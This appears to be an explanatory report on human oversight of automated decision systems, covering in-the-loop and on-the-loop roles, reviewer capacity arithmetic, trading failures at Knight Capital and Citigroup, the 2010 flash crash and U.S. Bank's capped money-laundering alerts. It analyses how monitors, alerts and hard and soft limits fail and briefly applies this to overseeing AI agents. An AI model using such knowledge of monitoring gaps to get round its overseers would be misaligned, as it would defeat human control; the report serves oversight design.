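# Human oversight of automated decisions: whether reviewers keep pace with algorithms

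## What does it mean to keep a person in the loop?

Human oversight of an automated system means that at least one person supervises what the system does, usually with the authority to change its operation or its effects. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which gives this definition, treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. Software makes mistakes that testing cannot entirely find beforehand, and a person who looks at the result may notice what the designers missed. Banks rely on oversight when software scores loan applications, and welfare offices do when software works out who is entitled to a benefit. The EU's AI Act requires it for the systems the Act classes as high-risk. This report uses "reviewer" for anyone who does the checking, including loan officers and caseworkers.

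### In the loop, on the loop and above it

The phrase "keeping a human in the loop" covers some quite different jobs. Loan decisions show the differences. Suppose a bank has software that reads an applicant's income, debts and repayment history and recommends whether to lend.

A loan officer is in the loop when she must approve or decide each application before an algorithm's recommendation takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person in this position to a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without her. Their test is purely causal, so an officer who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day without reading anything is still in the loop, because the bank would not make the loans without her clicks.

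With a human on the loop, the software grants and refuses loans by itself while a loan officer monitors it and can step in. Baum and Laux call the officer in this role a switch. On her screen, this can look much like being in the loop. She is in the loop if the software waits for her approval, and on the loop if it lends unless she objects within ten minutes. The difference is large when she falls ill. If she was in the loop, applications pile up and applicants complain. If she was on it, the software keeps making loans, perhaps without anyone noticing that the monitoring has stopped.

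Somebody also has to decide what the software may do. At the bank this might be a credit committee that caps the size of an automatic loan, sets the score below which the software refuses, and checks the totals each month to see how many borrowers defaulted and whether some group of applicants fared worse than before. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this role "over the loop". Baum and Laux instead count reviewing logs afterwards and setting limits ahead of time as two more ways of being on the loop. Under either name, the committee shapes future decisions but cannot help an applicant whom the software wrongly refused this morning. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, issued in January 2020, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms. Because usage varies, anyone comparing two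 policies has to look past the labels to what the person does.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, having a person approve every case gives the strongest control but is the slowest method, and it turns into rubber-stamping when volume rises. A committee can oversee any volume but learns late of harm to individuals. The book recommends combining these roles according to what is at stake. A bank might let software settle small loans, such as overdrafts, while an officer monitors it, but require the officer's signature for large mortgages and for vulnerable applicants. The same officer would then be in the loop for mortgages and on the loop for overdrafts. People can also disagree about which step counts as the decision. Baum and Laux note that the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself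 be an automated decision, even though a lender then grants or refuses the loan.

### Where the idea came from

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the idea of keeping a person in the loop to three traditions, and the person had a different job in each.

In aircraft and industrial plants, the person's job was to prevent harm. Automatic controllers took over the routine work of flying or running a process, and the pilot or operator stayed on to supervise and to step in when something went wrong. The loop was literal. Sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions to motors and valves, the machine moves, and the readings change. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) identify what may be one of the earliest drawings of a person in such a loop, from work on remotely controlled machines by the engineer Thomas Sheridan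 and his colleagues.

In the debate about robotic weapons, the person in the loop became someone who authorises the machine's actions. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) says a weapon has a human in the loop if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, and a human on the loop if an operator can override what it does. A few months later, Human Rights Watch (2013) added that a weapon that technically has a human on the loop is effectively out of the loop when supervision is too limited, a qualification that applies well beyond weapons.

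In machine learning, the person in the loop teaches the system by labeling the examples it learns from. In a method called active learning, the software keeps sending an annotator the examples it is most uncertain about. This improves the system but does not put anyone between a decision and the person it affects. Wilson and colleagues point out that nobody designed these learning loops to provide oversight.

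Mitchell and colleagues argue that one person, the user of an AI agent, is now responsible for all of this. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. The user has to prevent unintended harm and authorise consequential actions, and developers can use the record of those choices to train the system further.

Wilson and colleagues would use the metaphor much more sparingly. Decision systems mostly lack the feedback that defines a control loop (a bank that refuses an applicant does not find out whether she would have repaid). They compare loose use of the phrase to greenwashing because it reassures people without specifying what the human does. This complaint is fair when the phrase is used alone, but it is weaker against Baum and Laux's distinction, which depends only on whether the decision would go out without the person.

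### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs more than the right position to change an outcome. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person oversees a system effectively only if she has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions and attention, and intentions that fit the role. In an office, this means she needs information, time, competence, authority and a motive to use them.

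The loan officer needs to see the reasons for a recommendation as well as the score, and she needs evidence to check it against, such as the applicant's bank statements. She also needs time to read that evidence. Time pressure can keep her from understanding the case and, in extreme cases, the option to override can close before anyone could use it. She also has to know lending well enough to recognise a bad recommendation, and the software well enough to know where it tends to go wrong.

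Authority is harder to verify, because a manager can take away the authority that a procedure manual grants. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives an example from Poland, where employment offices used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

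Motive is the easiest condition to overlook. EDPS also cites experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The researchers used two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias, and found that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. At the bank, an officer with a monthly sales target would have a reason to approve a doubtful loan, and she would have another if her manager demanded a written report for every override.

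Even willing and well-equipped reviewers face two difficulties, both of which make a reliable system harder to check than an unreliable one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely with a reliable system, because people then have good reason to turn their attention elsewhere. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals as a monitoring task goes on. An officer who has just read two hundred sound recommendations is therefore less likely to notice that the next one is unsound.

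### Four tests of keeping pace

A bank may meet all these conditions when it starts using the software, but its reviewers may still fall behind later. Whether they keep pace depends on the answers to four questions, each of which the bank can test.

Review capacity is the number of cases that the available reviewers can properly examine in a given time. Coverage is the share of the system's outputs that a person examines at all. Suppose a bank's software handles 10,000 applications a day, and the bank has ten officers who can each properly examine 40 a day. Capacity is then 400 cases a day, and coverage is 4 per cent.

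Do they catch the errors in the cases they examine? The share they catch is the detection rate, which the bank can measure by placing known errors (seeded errors) among the real cases. Say that 2 per cent of the software's decisions are wrong, which makes 200 a day, and that the officers catch three-quarters of the errors they come across. If they pick their cases at random, about 8 errors will cross their desks and they will catch 6. With random selection the general rule is

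$$\text{share of all errors caught} = \text{coverage} \times \text{detection rate},$$

which here gives 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03, or 3 per cent.

The bank can catch far more errors by sending the officers the 400 riskiest applications. If half of the day's errors are among them, the same ten people catch 75 errors instead of 6. The gain depends on the rule used to select the applications, and no officer sees the errors it misses. The EDPS accepts random sampling where the volume is too high for anything else, but warns that reviewers then see decisions only after they have taken effect, and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed.

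The bank cannot raise coverage simply by ordering it. If it told its ten officers to sign off all 10,000 applications, each officer would have under 29 seconds per case in an eight-hour day with no breaks. The log would show 100 per cent coverage, but the detection rate would probably fall sharply. The usual result is nominal review, which is recorded but has little chance of changing the outcome.

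Reviewers' knowledge of a system can go out of date. A loan officer may learn from experience that the software undervalues income from self-employment, and look out for it. If the supplier then retrains the model, that weakness may disappear and a new one appear, in which case she will be checking the wrong applications. Her knowledge can also go out of date without an update. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes model drift, a decline in performance over time, among the risks of AI systems. At a bank, drift can set in because this year's borrowers no longer resemble those in the model's training data. To test whether its officers' knowledge is current, the bank could ask them where the present version goes wrong and compare their answers with the model's recent errors.

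A loan officer can keep up with every change to the software and still lose the ability to tell a sound borrower from an unsound one, because people acquire that ability by assessing borrowers and the software now does the assessing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem for plant operators in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. The bank can check whether officers have kept the skill by giving them some applications with the software's recommendation removed.

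Passing one test is weak evidence of passing the others. For example, hiring twenty more officers would triple the bank's coverage, but the officers still wouldn't know any more about last month's update.

### After the approval

All of these answers change after the system is approved. Applications may double while the number of officers stays the same. An improved model makes fewer errors, but this also gives officers less to find and so less reason to stay alert. Their skills fade over years, too slowly to notice from day to day.

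The bank may not control when its system changes. Baum and Laux place the user's cycle of setting up, running and inspecting a system within the supplier's longer period of responsibility, which includes updates. The system can therefore become different from the one the bank approved even if the bank changes none of its settings. Gaube and colleagues conclude that checking individual outputs as they appear needs at least two further layers of oversight: people who follow the system's performance across many cases and can have it retrained or redesigned, and people who enforce its legal and contractual obligations. PDPC calls deciding how far to involve a human "an iterative and ongoing process" and recommends that organisations keep reviewing the risks.

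How often review is needed depends on how fast the systems change. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) said that the length of software task the latest AI models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months in 2019 and roughly every four months by 2024. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that she also called relying on a human in the loop for everything an AI agent does "unlikely to be realistic". PDPC's 2020 framework had already given high-speed trading as its example of a process in which a human in the loop would be unfeasible.

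## What happened to human control when trading was automated?

For most of its history, securities trading required human involvement. In 1989 most trades were still agreements between two people, made by telephone or on a trading floor. In the 1990s many traders moved to computers, but they usually typed in the orders themselves. Algorithms took over large parts of this work only after 2000.

An investor who wants to sell a large holding now makes one decision where a trader used to make hundreds. The CFTC, the US regulator of futures markets, describes an investor choosing an algorithm from a drop-down menu and setting, for example, how long the sale may take and what share of the market's trading volume it may account for. The investor clicks "OK" and the algorithm starts sending orders. The investor is in the loop when approving the overall instruction, but at best somebody is on the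 loop for the orders that follow, watching them on a screen. Nobody can check those orders one by one, because the fastest algorithms react to the market within millionths or billionths of a second, as Min and Borch note in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (2022). Human control therefore depends on the limits people set beforehand and whether anyone can stop the algorithm in time.

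### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in one afternoon. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 points down, as MarketWatch reported in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Staff of the CFTC and the SEC, the US securities regulator, spent almost five months investigating. They focused on a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth $4.1 billion.

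According to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, the company set its algorithm to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. For the company's one sale of similar size in the preceding twelve months, the algorithm had taken account of price and time as well as volume.

The new setting was dangerous because a high volume of trading does not mean that many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and resell within moments, bought the first contracts and then began selling too. Volume rose, and the fund's algorithm responded by sending more sell orders, as CNNMoney explained in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., it sold about 35,000 contracts. The algorithm did not malfunction. It stayed within the limit its user had chosen, but the user had based that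 limit on trading volume, which was the wrong quantity.

At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Mother Jones (2010) quoted the investigators' finding that selling pressure eased during the pause, buyers came back, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund's algorithm, the original seller, kept selling until 2:51 even as the market rose. People at the exchange had written the rule for the pause beforehand, so nobody there had to notice the crash and decide to stop trading.

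The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, but this is a single episode, and other automatic stops that day helped less. Min and Borch report that earlier trading halts on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) did not calm the market. Some pauses may even have made things worse. The exchange's public price data fell more than 20 seconds behind for some shares, while the faster feed it sold directly to trading firms lagged by less than a hundredth of a second. Firms compare the two feeds as a safety check, and many of their systems stopped trading when the feeds disagreed, which took buyers out of a falling market. The official investigators did not think these pauses played a dominant role, but later researchers disagreed. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whom Min and Borch quote, concluded that a check that was prudent for each firm might have produced disorder for all of them.

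MacKenzie also found that the few human specialists still trading on the NYSE floor limited some of the turmoil. Their predecessors had a duty to buy when prices fell, even at a loss. Most of today's algorithmic market makers have weaker duties, and at some exchanges they may withdraw when prices become extremely volatile.

### Judgement moves into limits

After the crash, US regulators strengthened circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too far too quickly. In November 2010 the SEC adopted its market access rule, which requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that stop orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits or are plainly erroneous. The broker has to review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive has to certify them. In Europe, MiFID II, a law that took effect in 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm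 to have suitable limits and to test and monitor their systems. Firms also installed kill switches, which cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

Under these rules, people still exercise judgement, but they set limits rather than decide on individual sales. Someone decides months ahead how large any sale may be, or how far a price may move before the software stops. The credit committee that caps the size of automatic loans does the same job. A good limit works at any speed, even when nobody is paying attention, but someone has to imagine the failure in advance.

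### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. A software error cost the firm more than $460 million in one morning, just over a year after the market access rule began to apply to it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains in detail how this happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

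The error was in SMARS, the software that took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. An old SMARS function, Power Peg, relied on a counter of the shares traded so far to determine when to stop sending orders. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to a different part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if switched on.

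Seven years later, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join an NYSE programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August 2012. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting in each order) that had once activated Power Peg. Reusing the flag would have been harmless if Knight had replaced the old code on all eight servers, but a technician copied the new code to only seven. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

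Knight had a warning before any damage was done. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The market did not open until 9:30, which left almost an hour and a half to investigate. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

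When the market opened, the eighth server began to process 212 customer orders but could not detect when it had filled them. In 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position build up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring tool did not display limits, so staff had to remember them. It also raised no automatic alerts, and its figures ran late when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the positions in it had come from.

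Knight therefore had humans on the loop who saw almost at once that something was wrong, but the faulty trading continued for 45 minutes. The firm had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technologists searched for the cause while SMARS kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. By the end, Knight had about $6.65 billion in unintended stock positions, over three thousand times the account's limit. A competitor soon acquired the firm.

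The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented this. That is probably right, but such a remedy is easier to think of afterward. An automatic stop would have protected Knight against errors nobody had anticipated. The firm already used such stops for some of its trading strategies when their losses exceeded a set amount, but it had none that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders going in.

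Before the market access rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff and their colleagues listed the firm's controls, confirmed that these worked as intended, and concluded that Knight complied. But they did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the problem at that desk but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The firm paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

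### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later a trader at Citigroup's London broker made a much simpler mistake, and this time the firm had many more controls in place. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (*Final Notice*, 2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (*Final Notice*, 2024), investigated and fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million.

The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the order screen's field for units of a share index instead of the field for the basket's value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

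The trader checked the value before continuing, but the field they checked multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was down that morning, so the software used a default price of minus 1 and the screen showed minus 58,000,000. The trader, who expected 58 million, carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings. It showed only 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screenfuls. Most of the warnings came from soft blocks, which a trader can override, and 65 came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them without scrolling down.

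What happened next allows an unusually direct comparison between the controls, because they all faced the same order within a quarter of an hour.

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Soft blocks on the basket's total value, each order's value and each order's share of normal trading | The trader overrode all of them |
| Hard blocks on single orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares | Cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion |
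| Final confirmation box showing a total of about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | Rejected 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Two teams monitoring in real time | Neither alerted the trader |
| The trader's own look at a risk report | Led the trader to cancel the rest, after sales of $1.4 billion |

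The regulators rightly criticised the design of the pop-up, but poor design cannot explain why the trader also missed the error in the confirmation box that followed. That box contained only a few figures and correctly showed a total more than three thousand times the intended sale. Habit may be a better explanation. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk had said that traders frequently received the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. This is only one person's account, but people who often see a warning on ordinary days have little reason to read it each time. Users who approve an AI agent's actions face similar prompts.

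One of the soft blocks, which anybody could override, checked the right quantity. It applied to any basket with a total value above $100 million. But the missing data feed affected this warning too, so it showed only that the software could not find the value, and it appeared at the bottom of the list. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket, which nobody could override. The firm had introduced it in 2013 and never extended it to London. Its limit was $4 billion, forty times as high as London's soft limit, but it would still have cancelled the whole order.

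#### The people who were supposed to be watching

Citigroup had a team whose main job was to monitor orders from its own trading desks. On 2 May, a public holiday in the UK, that team was on leave. It had handed over the monitoring at 8:48, eight minutes before the pop-up, to a desk that normally monitored orders from outside clients.

Within six seconds, the covering desk's monitoring screen received 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. According to the PRA, staff could also see from the screen that all of these orders came from one trader. The covering desk escalated none of the alerts. When share prices fell, its staff telephoned other desks and read the newswires to find out what was happening, and answered clients' questions about the fall. They did not learn that Citigroup was involved until a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the order.

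A separate team monitored for signs of disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team could see only eight. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about twenty minutes after the cancellation, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The trader who made the error also caught it, partly by luck. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk report to check that a junior colleague had booked another trade correctly. The trader expected to see that the desk held $1.075 billion more in shares than it owed. Instead, the report showed a shortfall of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30.

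This last check worked where the others had failed because the trader had a definite figure in mind, the report this time showed a different one, and there was still time to act. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day and had sold less than 1 per cent of what it had received. Even so, one index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

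#### Hard blocks need looking after

Citigroup's record shows that replacing soft blocks with hard ones isn't enough. One of its automatic controls suspended trading in a share once the price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only 8 orders. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more. Citigroup restored the 5 per cent threshold four days after the incident.

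In another of the firm's systems, traders changed a limit on quote size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that company policy required. They did not know they needed it. Of these changes, 31 raised the limit.

Controls can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off some duplicate checks in its order-routing software, and a bug disabled several others at the same time, including the one that detected repeated orders. That May, the software sent about 600 orders a second for a single share, over a million in total. An exchange spotted the problem, but Citigroup's own monitors missed it because the disabled check for repeated orders could not alert them.

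The firm had heard about many of these weaknesses. Its auditors reported in 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders in parts of its share-trading business were overriding soft blocks appropriately. In November of that year, they tested 31 controls in the business line where the 2022 error later occurred. Only three were automated, and they rated 61 per cent of the 31 as effective.

### Whether the rules worked

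Knight and Citigroup both broke rules that already required them to have suitable controls. These cases do not show that such rules are useless, because regulators investigate the orders that get through, and nobody publishes notices about the orders that hard blocks stop. Although the enforcement record is a good source on how limits fail, it is therefore a poor guide to how often they do.

There is less evidence about whole markets. Min and Borch cite research from 2012 and 2013 that found about fourteen small flash crashes on an average trading day, but that research is too early to show whether most of the rules worked. Sudden price swings still happened after the reforms of 2010. In October 2014, the prices of US Treasury notes rose sharply for six minutes and fell back over the next six, for no apparent reason. Min and Borch also think that a firm could satisfy the wording of MiFID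 II without making markets much more stable, because the law lets firms decide which controls are suitable.

Their fieldwork includes a rare description of a kill switch in use. Between 2017 and 2020 they and their colleagues carried out 189 interviews in the industry and closely studied one London firm, Tyler Capital. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both transatlantic cables that connected the firm to its trading system near Chicago. The system could keep trading because it ran on a server next to the exchange's computers, but staff in London could no longer monitor it at full speed. They called in the relevant people, tried the exchange's slower monitoring tool, judged it inadequate, and activated the kill switch.

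Tyler Capital had lost no money at that point. It withdrew only because it could not monitor its system properly, a stricter standard than most firms apply. A kill switch can stop an algorithm instantly once someone decides to use it, but Tyler Capital took almost 30 minutes to decide to withdraw, two-thirds of the time in which Knight ruined itself. Min and Borch expect that a failure in trading would have prompted a faster response. They think Tyler Capital had probably gone further than most of its competitors, but they still conclude that people and procedures need automatic controls as a backup.

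### The people who turn rules into limits

If control now lies mostly in limits, it depends largely on the people who write them. In the UK's bond, currency and commodity markets, compliance officers, risk analysts and software developers have become essential to putting an algorithm into use, according to *The practical consequences of the transformation of the UK fixed income, currency, and commodity markets* (Culley, 2024). Compliance officers used to be concerned mainly with how traders behaved, but now they also have to judge software.

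Marc Lenglet points out in *Conflicting Codes and Codings* (2011) that a trading algorithm has to satisfy two kinds of code, the program itself and the code of conduct that sets out accepted practice in the market. Somebody has to reconcile the two, and they are written in very different terms. A regulation may forbid a firm to contribute to a disorderly market, but a programmer needs to know the specific threshold at which to stop an order. In *Squaring the speed of light*, Lenglet and Mol (2016) followed this translation of rules into code inside a French brokerage firm, where a tool called the "Blackbox" was central to how the firm regulated access to the market.

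MacKenzie's research covers more of the industry but focuses less on compliance. According to a Cato Institute review, he conducted 337 interviews for his book *Trading at the Speed of Light*, including with exchange staff and with founders and employees of high-frequency trading firms.

There is some evidence that regulation can strengthen the position of compliance staff. A 2013 German law required firms to label their orders so that regulators could trace each one to the algorithm behind it. Min and Borch cite a study by Nathan Coombs, who found that the requirement gave compliance officers more power and brought them closer to the firms' daily operations. Coombs acknowledged that the regulators he interviewed might have viewed their own work too favourably.

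Knight's compliance department had formal responsibility but incomplete knowledge of the software. Its written description of the firm's controls left out whole trading desks, and the department added one of them only in July 2012, the month before the disaster. Employees also disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

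Trading firms ran into several of the problems that people who supervise AI now face. Trading software acts faster than anyone can follow, and it can go wrong in ways nobody foresaw. The staff who monitor it see nothing unusual on most days, but when something goes wrong they may receive hundreds of alerts in a few seconds.

Some of the remedies also apply to AI agents. Tyler Capital's system devises its own trading strategies through machine learning, yet a hard limit on order size works as well on it as on any other system, because the limit applies regardless of how the software arrived at the order. An organisation can likewise cap what an AI agent spends, or deny it access to a customer database, without understanding the agent's reasoning.

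But trading has advantages that most work lacks. An order's value, price and quantity are all numbers, so software can instantly check them against limits. Orders have to pass through an exchange, which can pause trading for everyone. Mistakes also tend to show up quickly as a loss or an unexpected position. When a welfare office wrongly refuses a benefit, the error may not come to light for months, and no central body can pause all such decisions at once.

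The greatest difference is the kind of error that a limit can catch. Citigroup's hard blocks responded to the size of an order. If the trader had sold $58 million of the wrong shares, no size limit would have stopped the sale, because the amount would have been normal. Most of the mistakes that a loan officer or a caseworker looks for are of this kind, where the amount is plausible and the form is complete but the decision is wrong for the applicant.

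Financial firms also have duties like this, such as dealing fairly with clients and recommending only suitable investments. In NYU's *Compliance Personnel*, the law professor Onnig Dombalagian argues that algorithms can detect patterns but cannot formulate principles of conduct. A firm can collect data on its dealings and write rules of thumb that imitate a standard of fairness. Dombalagian worries that compliance officers may then come to treat the limits of the software as the limits of their job.

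## What happened when compliance software raised more alerts than staff could check?

An exchange can reject an order for being too large, but a bank cannot identify money laundering by the size of a payment, because criminals mostly send amounts that lawful customers also send. A transfer of $9,000 may pay for a used car or may be the proceeds of a fraud. Banks therefore use software to flag unusual payments and staff to judge each one. This software is a form of regulatory technology, or regtech, which firms use to meet their legal duties.

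### From a payment to a report

In the United States, a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that somebody is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. FinCEN states this test in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) against U.S. Bank.

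As brokers do with trading rules, the bank has to turn a phrase like "reason to suspect" into something a program can measure. Some rules look for known patterns, such as a customer who keeps depositing slightly less than $10,000 in cash, because banks must report cash transactions above that amount. Other programs score each transaction by how unusual it is for that customer. The bank sets a threshold, and any transaction that scores above it produces an alert for an analyst to examine. The analyst decides whether the activity has an innocent explanation, needs deeper investigation or should go into a report. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) calls this step triage.

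The analyst reviews the reports, but the software has in effect already ruled out human review of every payment below the threshold.

Most alerts are false alarms. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) cites an average of 95 per cent, and adds that most suspicious activity still goes undetected. Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when few payments are criminal. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is criminal, and the software catches it but also flags one lawful payment in 500. Out of 10,000 payments, it will flag the criminal one and 20 lawful ones, so about 95 per cent of its alerts will be false even though it was right about 99.8 per cent of the lawful payments. An analyst still has to work through all 21 alerts to find the criminal payment.

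### The arithmetic of review

A backlog grows whenever alerts arrive faster than reviewers can properly examine them. Suppose a bank has ten reviewers who can each examine 60 alerts a day, or 600 in total. Its software produces 500 alerts a day, and that number grows by 5 per cent a month. It reaches 579 in the third month and 608 in the fourth, which is more than the team can examine.

At first the gap is eight cases a day, which a manager could easily miss. By the twelfth month the software produces 898 cases a day. Assuming 21 working days a month, the backlog at the end of that year is about 27,000 cases, which would take the whole team nine weeks to clear even if no new cases came in.

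The bank has three options. It can hire, but its staff would have to grow as fast as the number of cases, to 15 reviewers by the end of the first year and 27 by the end of the second. It can examine each case less thoroughly, since ten people can get through 898 cases in an eight-hour day if they spend a little over five minutes on each instead of eight. Or it can raise the threshold so that the software flags a third fewer cases.

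The earlier rule for the share of errors that reviewers catch also gives the number they miss:

$$\text{errors that get through} = \text{cases} \times \text{error rate} \times (1 - \text{coverage} \times \text{detection rate})$$

An error here is a case the bank should report but won't unless a reviewer catches it. Suppose that 5 per cent of the cases in the twelfth month, or 45 a day, are errors, and that a reviewer who spends eight minutes on a case catches three-quarters of them.

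| What the bank does | Coverage | Detection rate | Errors that get through each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires five more reviewers | 100% | 75% | 11 |
| Spends five minutes on each case, and detection falls to 50% | 100% | 50% | 22 |
| Drops a third of the cases at random | 67% | 75% | 22 |
| Drops the third with the lowest risk, of which 1% are errors | 67% | 75% | 13 |

In this example, rushing reviews does as much damage as dropping cases at random, but it is harder to notice because the log still shows every case as reviewed.

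Flagging fewer cases can be sensible, as the last row shows. (The formula does not cover that row, because it assumes that errors are as common among the dropped cases as among the rest.) If nearly all the dropped cases are harmless, the bank misses two more errors a day than it would with five extra reviewers, but it saves five salaries. However, it can't know that they are harmless unless somebody checks some of them. In below-threshold testing, investigators do this by examining a sample of cases that fell just short of the threshold. If many of these need a report, the threshold is too high.

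### U.S. Bank caps its alerts

U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, chose to flag fewer cases. What followed is unusually well documented because in 2018 its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, agreed on a detailed statement of facts with federal prosecutors in the Southern District of New York.

In April 2004 the bank began using a program called SearchSpace, part of which scored transactions every month. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set this part to produce a fixed number of alerts. Investigators therefore got the same number of cases each month, however many others looked almost as suspicious, whereas a threshold based on risk would have produced more alerts when there was more suspicious activity. The number was highest in 2004, at 1,500 a month. By 2009 the bank had cut it to 500, although the bank had grown.

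In internal memoranda, the bank reasonably argued that investigators' time was better spent on its 22 "Queries", rules that looked for particular signs of suspicious activity and found it more often. But the bank capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts. It also stopped Queries from flagging an account again within 90 days of an alert, even if the first alert had led to a report. According to FinCEN, a limited review of three Queries in 2013 concluded that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been productive.

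For some wire transfers, staff chose which of the software's alerts to investigate. In June 2013 the software flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly including duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100, or less than 0.2 per cent.

The bank set the caps to match the size of its staff. For much of the period it had 25 to 30 investigators, and it still had only about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. The bank acknowledged in internal documents from as early as 2005 that the caps were "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a "risk item".

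In December 2009 the officer who ran the bank's anti-money-laundering programme sent his superior, the chief compliance officer, a memo asking for a meeting about staffing. He expected reports of suspicious activity that year to be up 47 per cent on 2007 and law enforcement enquiries to be up 123 per cent, while staff had grown by 15.6 per cent. He described the team as "stretched dangerously thin". He got no answer and sent a similar memo in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

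That July, his staff proposed a database of subpoenas and other legal demands that would have raised about 340 alerts a month. He turned it down because of the staff shortage he had been complaining about, replying that it was "not practical to take on UNTIL the staff is there to work them".

#### The tests that the bank stopped

The bank had carried out below-threshold testing since at least 2007, so it knew a good deal about what it was missing. The December 2009 memo mentioned 47 cases from just outside the SearchSpace threshold, and investigators had found that 17 of them, or 36 per cent, needed a report (the memo wrongly gave 26 per cent). In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests told the programme's head that the rate for four Queries had averaged between 30 and 80 per cent over the past year. The prosecutors' press release, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges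 Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018), put the rate at more than 25 per cent and as much as 80 per cent.

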